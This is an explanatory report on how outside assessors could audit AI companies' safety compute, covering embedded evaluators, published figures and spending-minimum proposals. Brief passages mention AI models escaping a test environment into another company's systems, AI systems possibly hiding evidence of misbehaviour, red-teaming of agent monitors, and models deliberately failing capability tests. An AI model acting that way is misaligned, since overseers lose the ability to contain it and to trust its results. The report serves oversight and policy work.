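METR wrote two versions of that review. One assessed the report as it stood on 27 April. The other, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make and explained how the two reviews differed. A spending audit should also show what changed between versions. If a company lowers its safety figure from 10 million hours to 8.5 million after an assessor objects, readers should see both numbers, because the correction is evidence of how reliable the company's own checks are.

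### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the arrangement in a September 2026 essay, and OpenAI promised a similar one, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. McCandlish said METR's review of acceleration was separate from this commitment because it began well before.

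Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Withholding the architecture could hamper an audit of compute, because the usual estimate of training FLOPs requires the model's parameter count.

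Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public. Evaluators in the highest tier, which so far includes only METR, have similar publication rights and employee-like access. An assessor of safety spending would need at least the middle tier, because a company with a veto over publication could suppress a high rejection rate.

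These terms came out of difficult negotiations. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that redactions and limits on access be disclosed.

Independence is harder to ensure, since the companies choose their evaluators. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the nonprofit takes no payment for assessing risks, but companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research. An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill to keep its access might hesitate to reject 30 of the company's safety jobs. Publishing rejection rates would help, because readers could notice an evaluator that never rejects anything.

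Some critics also think the team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to find real problems in the areas they have time to examine, but says their work can't provide assurance about the rest.

Krell is probably right about a general review of a company's risks, in which the evaluators decide where to look and nobody knows what they missed. A spending audit is a much smaller task. Six people working full-time could read 200 jobs in less than four weeks, at a total of 800 hours. Because the jobs are a random sample, the assessor can also calculate the likely error from leaving the other jobs unread.

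Embedded evaluators could test the labelling system as well as the labels. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Employees of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did similar work at OpenAI, and METR published that work in October. To test safety spending labels in the same way, an evaluator could submit deliberately mislabelled jobs and count how many the company's internal reviewer catches. This will become more important if AI agents start to submit and label jobs themselves. METR has warned that AI systems may cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and has said that companies should protect their monitoring tools accordingly.

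### Employees who report relabelling

The people who relabelled a project know they did it, and so do many of their colleagues. A whistleblower can tell an assessor exactly where to look, which is especially valuable when the false entry is small. Suppose a reported total of 10 million GPU-hours includes one falsely labelled project of 50,000. A sample of 200 jobs would miss the project with a probability of 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Even if the sample included a job from the project, it would probably be one doubtful job among many.

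If a whistleblower names particular jobs, the assessor should review the whole project they belong to and estimate the overstatement in everything else from the random sample. Adding the named jobs to that sample would make the rest of the company's records look worse than they are. A tip can be mistaken or malicious, so the assessor also has to check it against the job log and the project plan.

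Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on AI risks, according to UA.News. This helps with ordinary questions, but an employee who wants to report a manager also needs protection, because in a shared office the manager may notice who went to see the evaluators. An anonymous channel outside the company is safer for the employee, although the assessor may find it harder to ask follow-up questions.

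The sampling audit can also protect employees. If the assessor privately interviews someone from each of the 200 jobs, a researcher with something to report will be one of many people interviewed. The company could still guess the source if only three people knew about the relabelling.

### Who has to trust whom

Every method replaces some of the trust in the developer with trust in someone else.

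| Method | What it can confirm | Who has to trust whom |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices | Which chips the company rented, and for how long | The regulator trusts the cloud provider, which may be the developer's business partner |
| Chip inventory | How many chips the company owned | The regulator trusts the inspectors to find every site, and the chip makers to report their sales |
| Power readings | Roughly how busy the chips were | The regulator trusts whoever runs the meter |
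| Workload classification | Whether the chips were training models or running them | The regulator trusts the provider's software, and the developer trusts the provider not to misuse what it learns |
| Snapshots and recomputation | Which training runs took place | The regulator and the developer both trust the chip maker's firmware |
| Confidential computing | That a particular program ran | The regulator and the developer both trust the maker of the secure hardware |
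| Sampling audit | Roughly how many of the reported hours fit the definition | The public trusts the reviewers' judgement, and the developer trusts them with its plans |
| Embedded evaluator | What the company did with the results | The public trusts an evaluator that the developer chose, and the developer trusts the evaluator's security |
| Whistleblower | Where a particular false label is | The employee trusts the assessor to protect their identity, and the assessor trusts the employee enough to investigate |

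Developers also have reason to worry about whether outside reviewers can keep their information secure. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that holds several developers' research plans would be an attractive target, so developers can reasonably insist that reviewers read job records on the developers' own machines.

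A regulator gains most by combining methods that depend on different people. Invoices and workload classification both come from the cloud provider, so combining them offers little protection if the provider is helping the developer. Deception becomes much harder if outside reviewers also read a random sample of plans and staff can contact the reviewers privately. The developer would then need the provider's help, plans good enough to mislead the reviewers, and silence from everyone who knew what the jobs were really for.

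## Testing the figures AI companies have published

Most figures AI companies have published so far are single percentages, with little of the detail an auditor would want. A reader can still test each one by asking what the company counted, what total it divided by, which period it covered, what records it relied on, and who checked the result.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute. According to Gan, the company pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint shortens this to a promise to use "20% of its computing power on safety research". This leaves out that the pledge covered only compute already secured, which makes a very large difference at a company growing quickly.

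Suppose OpenAI's compute triples every year, and the company runs a fifth of its first-year stock on alignment throughout the four years:

| Year | All compute (first year = 1) | Pledged compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.2 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 27 | 0.2 | 0.7% |
| Total | 40 | 0.8 | 2% |

A reader who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute would expect ten times as much. The assumed tripling is not extreme, since Anthropic's spending on compute rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

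The terms can also be read in other ways. If "over four years" means that OpenAI would spread a fifth of one year's computing across the period, the pledge would come to 0.5 percent of the four-year total. If "secured" includes chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, and it had secured three times as many chips as it was running, the pledge would come to 6 percent. The highest of these results is twelve times the lowest.

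OpenAI gave the work to a new "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Within a year both men had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving 20 percent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly replied that Leike was right, and that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, but he gave no figure for compute.

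These accounts are good evidence that the team received less than it expected. They cannot show whether OpenAI has broken the pledge, because the four years run until July 2027 and the terms set no yearly amounts. In the example above, OpenAI could deliver nothing for three years and then meet the commitment with 3 percent of its fourth-year compute. Because the team responsible for superintelligence alignment no longer exists, an auditor would also have to decide which of the remaining teams' work counts as superintelligence alignment.

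### Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent

Anthropic's figure describes compute the company has already used. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates that about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research and development went to safety. The paper also covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents.

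The estimate covers the week from 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The total is research compute, so the figure excludes computing that serves customers and any safety filters that run alongside it.

Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it classed compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This rule is better than counting every doubtful job as safety, but it only covers work that serves both purposes equally. Suppose 4 of every 100 research hours serve safety alone, 2 serve mostly safety, and 3 serve both equally. A company that excludes only the last group reports 6 percent, which is less than the 9 percent it would get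 by counting all three groups but more than the 4 percent it would get by counting only the first. Whether Anthropic's figure is conservative therefore depends on how it treated work that was mostly, but not entirely, for safety.

Anthropic gave a second figure of 12 percent for research that AI agents carried out themselves. If both figures use the same definition and cover the same week, agents directed no more than about half of the research compute, because otherwise their safety work alone would have exceeded 6 percent of the total. If they directed a quarter, for example, their safety work made up 3 percent of the total (12 percent of 25 percent). The other three-quarters supplied the remaining 3 percent, so only 4 percent of that compute went to safety.

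A higher safety share for agents does not necessarily mean that Anthropic prefers to automate safety research. Large training runs use so much compute that, if people start most of them, safety will look like a small share of human-directed compute even if people and agents do similar amounts of safety work.

News coverage soon misstated what the figures measured. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the result as 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's "computing resources" going to "safety monitoring". This replaces research compute with all compute, and alignment and interpretability research with monitoring. It also makes two percentages of different totals look like the ends of a range. A company can reduce such mistakes by stating the total and the period in the same sentence as the percentage.

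The largest weakness of the 6 percent figure is that it covers a single week, which may not have been typical. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which should help if it uses the same definition each time and does not choose the weeks after seeing the results. The company also intends to let its embedded evaluators monitor metrics like these, but until they do, the figure depends on Anthropic's own labels.

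### What the registration statement adds

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic publicly filed to sell shares on the stock market, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Its registration statement, the document that US companies must file before such a sale, contains financial figures that outsiders previously had to estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used them to divide the company's computing bill:

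| $ billions | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers, at most | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of the 2026 bill, and that much only if the entire cost of serving them was compute. Training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent.

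None of these lines is for safety, and Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split of its shared compute between training, research and serving. As a result, nobody can reconcile the 6 percent with the accounts. The missing detail does not contradict the September estimate, since a company can label its jobs for a week without keeping separate accounts for each purpose all year.

As a rough estimate, if 6 percent of the $5.93 billion went to safety, Anthropic spent about $356 million on safety compute in half a year, or 4 percent of its total computing bill. This is probably more accurate than the $537 million obtained by applying 6 percent to the whole bill. However, the $5.93 billion includes internal use of Claude that may have had nothing to do with research, and the labelled week fell in July, just after the half-year ended. The estimate also excludes salaries.

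Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, but the filing does not give the share of each. If safety researchers tended to use older or cheaper chips, 6 percent of chip-hours would not be 6 percent of dollars. Converting the percentage into money therefore requires knowing which unit Anthropic used for its labels.

The accounts also show why one percentage reveals little about a trend. Anthropic's estimated spending on training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold in a year. The July figure is consistent with a safety budget that stayed the same in dollars, which would have reduced its share to about a fifth of what it had been, or with one that grew almost fivefold and kept its share.

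A registration statement has stronger legal backing than a blog post, because the US securities regulator reviews it and investors can sue over material misstatements, but half-year accounts in such filings are normally unaudited. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's filing plays down the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. If he is right, Anthropic has reason to emphasise its safety work to the public and its restraint on costs to investors, so an assessor should compare what it tells each audience.

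### A research project for $18,000

Anthropic has also published the cost of a single safety project. *When AI builds itself* describes how the company gave a group of AI agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored progress on a scale from how well the weak supervisor did alone to how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

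The compute cost comes to $22.50 per agent-hour, but this excludes the salaries of the people who chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. It also excludes the cost of training the model behind the agents, just as DeepSeek's reported training bill excluded the cost of its teacher model. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the method may need much more expensive work before it makes a real product safer.

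Even so, the example weakens the case for judging safety work by compute alone. A thousand projects at this price would cost $18 million, or 0.3 percent of the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in half a year. A company could add a lot of useful research of this kind while barely changing its safety share. According to Infobae, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training large frontier models. This is a reasonable defence of a low percentage, but a company relying on it should list the projects.

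### Why OpenAI's 2026 figures cannot be added

OpenAI published new figures after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. In August, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and shifted resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In an interview with MIT Technology Review that year, the company also mentioned a shift of 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety.

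Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that a monitoring system for OpenAI's riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI does not intend to charge customers for it.

It would be easy to add the two and conclude that OpenAI now spends 25 to 30 percent of its compute on safety. But the first is a share of compute that has moved from one use to another, while the second is an overhead, the extra cost of monitoring divided by the cost of the work being monitored. An overhead of 20 percent is smaller when expressed as a share of the total:

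monitoring share = (0.2 × covered work) ÷ (all other work + 0.2 × covered work)

If the covered work takes 10 million of a company's 100 million GPU-hours, monitoring adds 2 million, which is about 2 percent of the new total of 102 million. Even if the company monitored everything, monitoring would add 20 million hours, or 16.7 percent of a total of 120 million.

The same hours could also appear in both figures. Suppose a company has a fixed 100 million GPU-hours, moves 5 million of them to safety, and needs 4 million for monitoring. If the monitoring hours are separate, the two together take 9 percent of the total. If they come out of the 5 million, the two take 5 percent. Simply adding the two figures would give 25 percent.

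A report of a shift in compute also needs to state the starting share and how long the shift lasted. A company that moves 5 percent of its compute to safety might go from 1 percent to 6 percent, or from 10 to 15. A 10 percent shift that lasted only for a two-week pause would amount to 0.4 percent of a year's compute.

Neither percentage accounts for the pause. OpenAI gave up training time to strengthen its research systems and left its largest planned training run on hold. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. Delays like these may reduce risk more than many safety experiments do, but idle chips add no GPU-hours of safety research. A company should report delays separately, with dates, instead of including them in a spending share.

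### Counting people

When AI companies declined to provide staff numbers, a columnist published in Mint asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. It found 373 among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent.

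Glass.ai defined safety work broadly. It looked for people who align models with human values, keep them secure or protect users' mental health, and included some with general titles such as "member of technical staff". It also included temporary safety fellows and people who took part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Some of these people may not be employees, so the 373 could include people who are not among the 11,000.

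The opposite error is just as likely, since a researcher with a general title and a sparse LinkedIn profile might work on safety full time without being counted. The column acknowledges that the analysis probably misses relevant staff, and nobody can tell from public profiles which error is larger.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low. Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff at Anthropic. Anthropic replied that this "materially understates" the number whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was embedded across its key teams. OpenAI described its safety teams as large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not respond. Anthropic's objection is plausible because safety work can be spread across teams, as discussed earlier. But all three companies again declined to give their own numbers,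 so readers cannot check how large the undercount is.

Calculating a percentage of staff from Glass.ai's estimate requires a total employee count from the same date. According to thezvi, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, and Glass.ai's estimate of 119 is 2.2 percent of that. The company may have had far fewer employees when Glass.ai did its search, in which case the percentage is too low.

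Announcements that researchers have moved to safety need similar detail. If a company reassigns 100 people, an assessor should ask what they did before, what they do now, and how many still work on safety at the company six months later.

Headcount is also a poor measure of what people achieve. The column points out that DeepMind had about 4,000 staff, but a core team of about a dozen did most of its work on protein folding, for which its chief executive shared a Nobel Prize. It adds that one person was the main author of the long document setting out how Anthropic's Claude should behave. The columnist uses these examples to show that a celebrated project may be the work of only a few people. The examples also suggest that a small safety team can have a large effect, provided that managers act on its work.

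### What outside estimates can add

Epoch AI has divided spending at three AI companies into broad categories. Its figures for Anthropic come from press reports, while those for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents they published when they sold shares in January 2026.

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
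|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included above | 27% | 15% |

Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative", but they can be checked against the later draft filing. Epoch AI's two compute categories add up to $6.8 billion for 2025, about 7 percent below the $7.3 billion that the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, took from the filing. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an independent total, but it doesn't help determine safety's share, because safety researchers' salaries are counted under staff and their experiments under research compute.

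Epoch AI has also started to estimate how much compute the largest developers use. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). The estimates combine compute for research, training and serving customers. They count the chips each developer uses rather than the chips it owns, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). This is the right way to measure total compute when calculating the share that goes to safety, because counting only owned chips would make the total far too small for a developer that rents most of its chips.

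Estimates of a company's total compute could expose a published figure that was based on an old total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's use at about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier. World capacity also grew over that year, so OpenAI's total must have grown faster than world capacity.

Outsiders have these estimates of total compute for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but no figure for the share that goes to safety. Google DeepMind declined to give Mint's columnist a staff number, xAI did not answer, and Glass.ai's count did not cover Meta. These companies may do more or less safety work than Anthropic, so it would be a mistake to rank a company last because it has published nothing, or first because a rival published an unimpressive 6 percent.

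For the third edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025, a panel of AI researchers and governance specialists gave each company letter grades. Anthropic received the best score in every area, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind remained in the top three. The institute credited Anthropic with transparent risk assessment, a relatively well-developed safety framework and substantial investment in technical safety research.

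These grades cover things a spending figure misses, such as whether a company has planned what to do if a model proves dangerous. But "substantial investment" is a judgement, and a reader cannot convert a grade into dollars or GPU-hours. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also asked companies not to include confidential information in their survey answers, because it planned to publish them all. A company that treats its compute allocation as secret would leave it out, and the panel would know no more about it than the public.

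Another approach is to count published research. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, an analysis posted on an online forum, compares the safety share of three companies' publications. It concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from around 2023, and describes a negative trend since then. The author acknowledges that the analysis counts every publication equally, though a short blog post and a year-long project may take very different amounts of work. The author suggests weighting papers by their number of authors, which would help a little but would still miss safety work that a company keeps private. A company could also raise its safety share by splitting one safety paper into three.

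### The published figures side by side

The AI Futures Project has proposed a more complete disclosure in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026). Companies would regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and independent auditors would check the results. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown: 64 percent of compute for capability research, 4 percent for other research such as safety, 19 percent for customers, 4 percent for safeguard classifiers (models that screen for misuse) and 7 percent idle.

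These numbers are invented, but they make Anthropic's estimate easier to interpret. In the illustration, safety and other non-capability work takes 4 percent of all compute, or 5.9 percent of research compute. Adding the safeguard classifiers would raise the share of all compute to 8 percent. A company with this allocation could truthfully publish 4, 6 or 8 percent, so ranking companies by their headline figures would be meaningless unless they all counted the same work and divided by the same total.

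Anthropic's public benefit report, which the company plans to issue every year, would be a suitable place for a complete breakdown. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) explains how Anthropic judges its progress on goals that include solving the technical problems of AI safety.

| Figure | What it counts | Total | Period | Records | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge: 20% | Work on aligning superintelligence | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years, to July 2027 | A promise, not a measurement | None reported |
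| Anthropic: about 6% | Alignment, interpretability and evaluations, without evenly mixed work | Research compute | 13 to 20 July 2026 | The company's own labels | Planned, by embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic: about 12% | Safety work by AI agents | Research compute that agents direct | The same week | The company's own labels | Planned, by embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic's filing: at most 27% | Serving paying customers | All compute and infrastructure spending | January to June 2026 | Company accounts | Regulator's review; half-year figures normally unaudited |
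| OpenAI: 5 to 10% | Compute moved to safety | OpenAI's compute | 2026 | Statement in an interview | None reported |
| OpenAI: about 20% | Extra compute for monitoring | Compute for the monitored work | Announced August 2026 | Company blog post | None reported |
| Glass.ai: about 3.4% | 373 people in safety-related roles | More than 11,000 staff at four companies | 2026 | Public profiles and websites | Three companies dispute it without giving numbers |
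| Epoch AI: 42% | Anthropic's research compute, with no safety line | Anthropic's expenses | 2025 | Press reports | Compute total within about 7% of the later filing |

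## Setting a disclosure duty or a spending minimum

Companies published most of the safety figures in the previous section voluntarily, and they chose the definitions. A government could instead require every frontier developer to report its safety spending, or to spend a minimum share on safety. The Californian, New York and EU rules require neither, nor does the White House accord of September 2026.

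### What the current rules require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require companies to report what any of this costs.

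SB 53 might still apply to a spending figure that a company publishes voluntarily, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that relabelled capability research as safety and then announced a high safety share could be breaking that ban. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company with a vague definition of safety could easily claim this exemption. The law's special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who saw a capability project relabelled might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

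New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that bring it close to the Californian law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version drops the outside audit required in earlier drafts. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no spending requirement, but it creates an office to run the law and lets that office consider further reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". New York could therefore probably add a spending report by regulation.

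The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to regulating safety resources. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits them to giving the people who manage the most serious risks appropriate staff, money and computing resources, but sets no amount or share.

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results. Gan notes that the accord does not specify an amount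 of compute for safety research. An auditor can test whether a control works without knowing what it cost, so these audits don't have to produce a spending figure.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or testing method. But the companies agreed to meet to set standards, and they could use those meetings to adopt one definition of safety spending.

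Federal policy may change again soon. A federal task force created on 4 October 2026 is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The White House has also proposed that federal law override state AI laws, though this was still only a proposal in July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress adopted the proposal, a spending report required only by New York law could disappear.

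### Four options

Voluntary disclosure is quick to arrange, and it lets companies try out definitions of safety spending before a law fixes one. But a company can stop publishing when its figure falls, and the companies that do least on safety have the least reason to publish anything.

Mandatory disclosure without a target would make every company use the same definition of safety spending, calculate its share of the same type of total, and cover the same reporting period. The regulator would not need to know the right level of spending. Companies would also gain less from inflating the figure, since no penalty would depend on it. Some pressure to inflate it would remain, because journalists and investors would rank the results. Companies that expected a minimum later might also report high shares to persuade the government that no minimum was necessary, or low ones if they thought it would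 base the minimum on what companies already spent.

A spending minimum is the only one of these options that forces a company to do more on safety. A company that moves a tenth of its compute to safety under a voluntary pledge may fall behind its rivals, whereas a minimum applies to all of them. But companies can manipulate the spending figures that would determine penalties, and nobody has shown what the minimum should be, since even the one-third proposal came without a calculation.

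The government could also set a minimum that applies only once AI models reach a specified capability, such as fully automating software engineering. If models never got that far, the minimum would cost nothing. Regulators would also have time to practise checking reports before the minimum took effect. However, companies would have a reason to hide that their models had reached the specified capability.

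Mandatory disclosure is the best place to start, because a spending minimum needs the same definitions, records and audits. A regulator that introduced a minimum first would penalise companies based on figures that nobody yet knew how to check.

### The AI Futures Project's compute shares

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a minimum that could take effect when AI reaches a capability milestone. As an example, it suggested that frontier developers use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Its forecasts assume that these shares apply once AI can fully automate software engineering.

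The fictional developer from earlier sections uses 45 million of its 100 million GPU-hours for customers and 3 million solely for safety. Under the proposal those figures would rise to 70 million and 25 million, and everything else would have to fit into 5 million hours instead of 52 million. The main aim is to slow the development of more capable models. More safety research is one use for the compute this frees.

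The proposal would prevent relabelling in an unusual way, by requiring companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from anything they counted towards the 25 percent. Auditors would not have to decide whether each job was really safety research. If a company used the 25 percent to find a better training method, it would pay the whole cost and then have to hand the method to its competitors. It would do better to keep such work in the 5 percent, where it could stay secret.

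Publishing safety work removes much of the incentive to relabel capability research as safety, but it does not stop padding. A company could meet the minimum by running and publishing thousands of pointless tests. Outsiders could at least see these tests, which they cannot do when a company publishes only a percentage.

The AI Futures Project points out that if companies had to reveal everything, they might avoid using their newest code in safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to the models that matter most. The project would therefore allow exceptions for details such as a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors, who would see the full records, to approve further redactions.

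The proposal would also start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities. The minimum would rise towards 25 percent only if the first version produced safety research without too much capability progress. This caution makes the proposal more credible, but a regulator would still need a way to judge how much capability progress was too much.

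A developer could get around the minimum for serving customers by selling computing time to a friendly outside company, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would close this loophole by having developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Developers might also make their models deliberately fail the tests that decide when the minimums apply. Auditors could check for this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

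The group considers a second approach competitive with its own. Companies could keep their safety research private, while auditors checked its purpose and estimated how much the company would gain by using the findings to improve its models. That would protect more secrets, but auditors would again have to judge the purpose of the research, which publication was meant to avoid.

### Rewarding a change of use

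The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a US policy group that favours faster technological progress. In its 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP is more cautious about slowing companies down. It proposes that policymakers first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to other uses, such as serving customers, building new applications, making models safer, or preparing society for harm, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks.

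This has an advantage over a fixed share, because a company whose research posed no severe risk could carry on as before. IFP also wants policies to be worthwhile even if the risks never appear, and to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. Mandatory disclosure meets both tests fairly easily. A 25 percent minimum that applied immediately would probably fail the first, since it would be expensive even if the risks turned out to be small.

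But the proposal would not guarantee any additional safety research. A company could move all the affected compute to paying customers, which would satisfy IFP's aim of spreading AI's benefits but leave safety spending unchanged. IFP could reply that stopping the dangerous research is what reduces the risk. That reply is reasonable if the danger comes from the research itself, but weaker if the models customers already use also need better safeguards.

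### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

A spending minimum has to take compute from something else. Gan's 2026 model compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. It follows one company from when AI fully automates software engineering until AI outperforms top human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the company uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. In the model, a regulator tries to make a catastrophic loss of control less likely while limiting both the services customers lose and the delay to new AI models.

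The model assumes diminishing returns. The speed of capability progress depends on the square root of the compute used for it, so halving that compute reduces the speed to about 71 percent. The company would finish in 22.1 months instead of 18, because its total compute keeps growing. Half of safety learning happens without any dedicated compute, and the rest also follows a square root:

learning rate = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

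Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore raises the learning rate by only about a fifth.

An extra GPU-hour of safety research teaches the company the same amount wherever it comes from. If it comes from customers, they lose some service now and new models arrive on time. If it comes from capability research, researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability, but the company also spends longer operating risky models. Customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free when capability research ends. Gan calculated how much risk each choice removes for every unit of service that customers lose. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison matters:

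| Source of the extra safety compute | Risk removed per unit of lost service |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 0.111 |

If customers will be able to use the chips, delaying the finish would harm them substantially, so it is better to take the compute from them now. Otherwise, it is better to slow capability research. But when capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, slowing it is better in either case, because each percentage point taken from it causes less delay.

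Gan argues that Anthropic is probably in this position because at least 73 percent of its compute spending does not go to serving paying customers. But some of that spending goes to free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

The model's probabilities of catastrophe are assumptions. Gan took the 75 percent risk at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Under the best tested schedule that takes compute only from customers, the risk falls to 51 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead, the risk falls to 14 percent. These results depend on the assumptions, so a regulator should not quote them as the benefit of a real policy.

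That schedule is useful mainly for its shape. It puts over a third of compute into safety at the start, then returns the share to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent costs customers the same but leaves the risk at 58 percent. Early safety work is worth more because it protects against everything that comes later.

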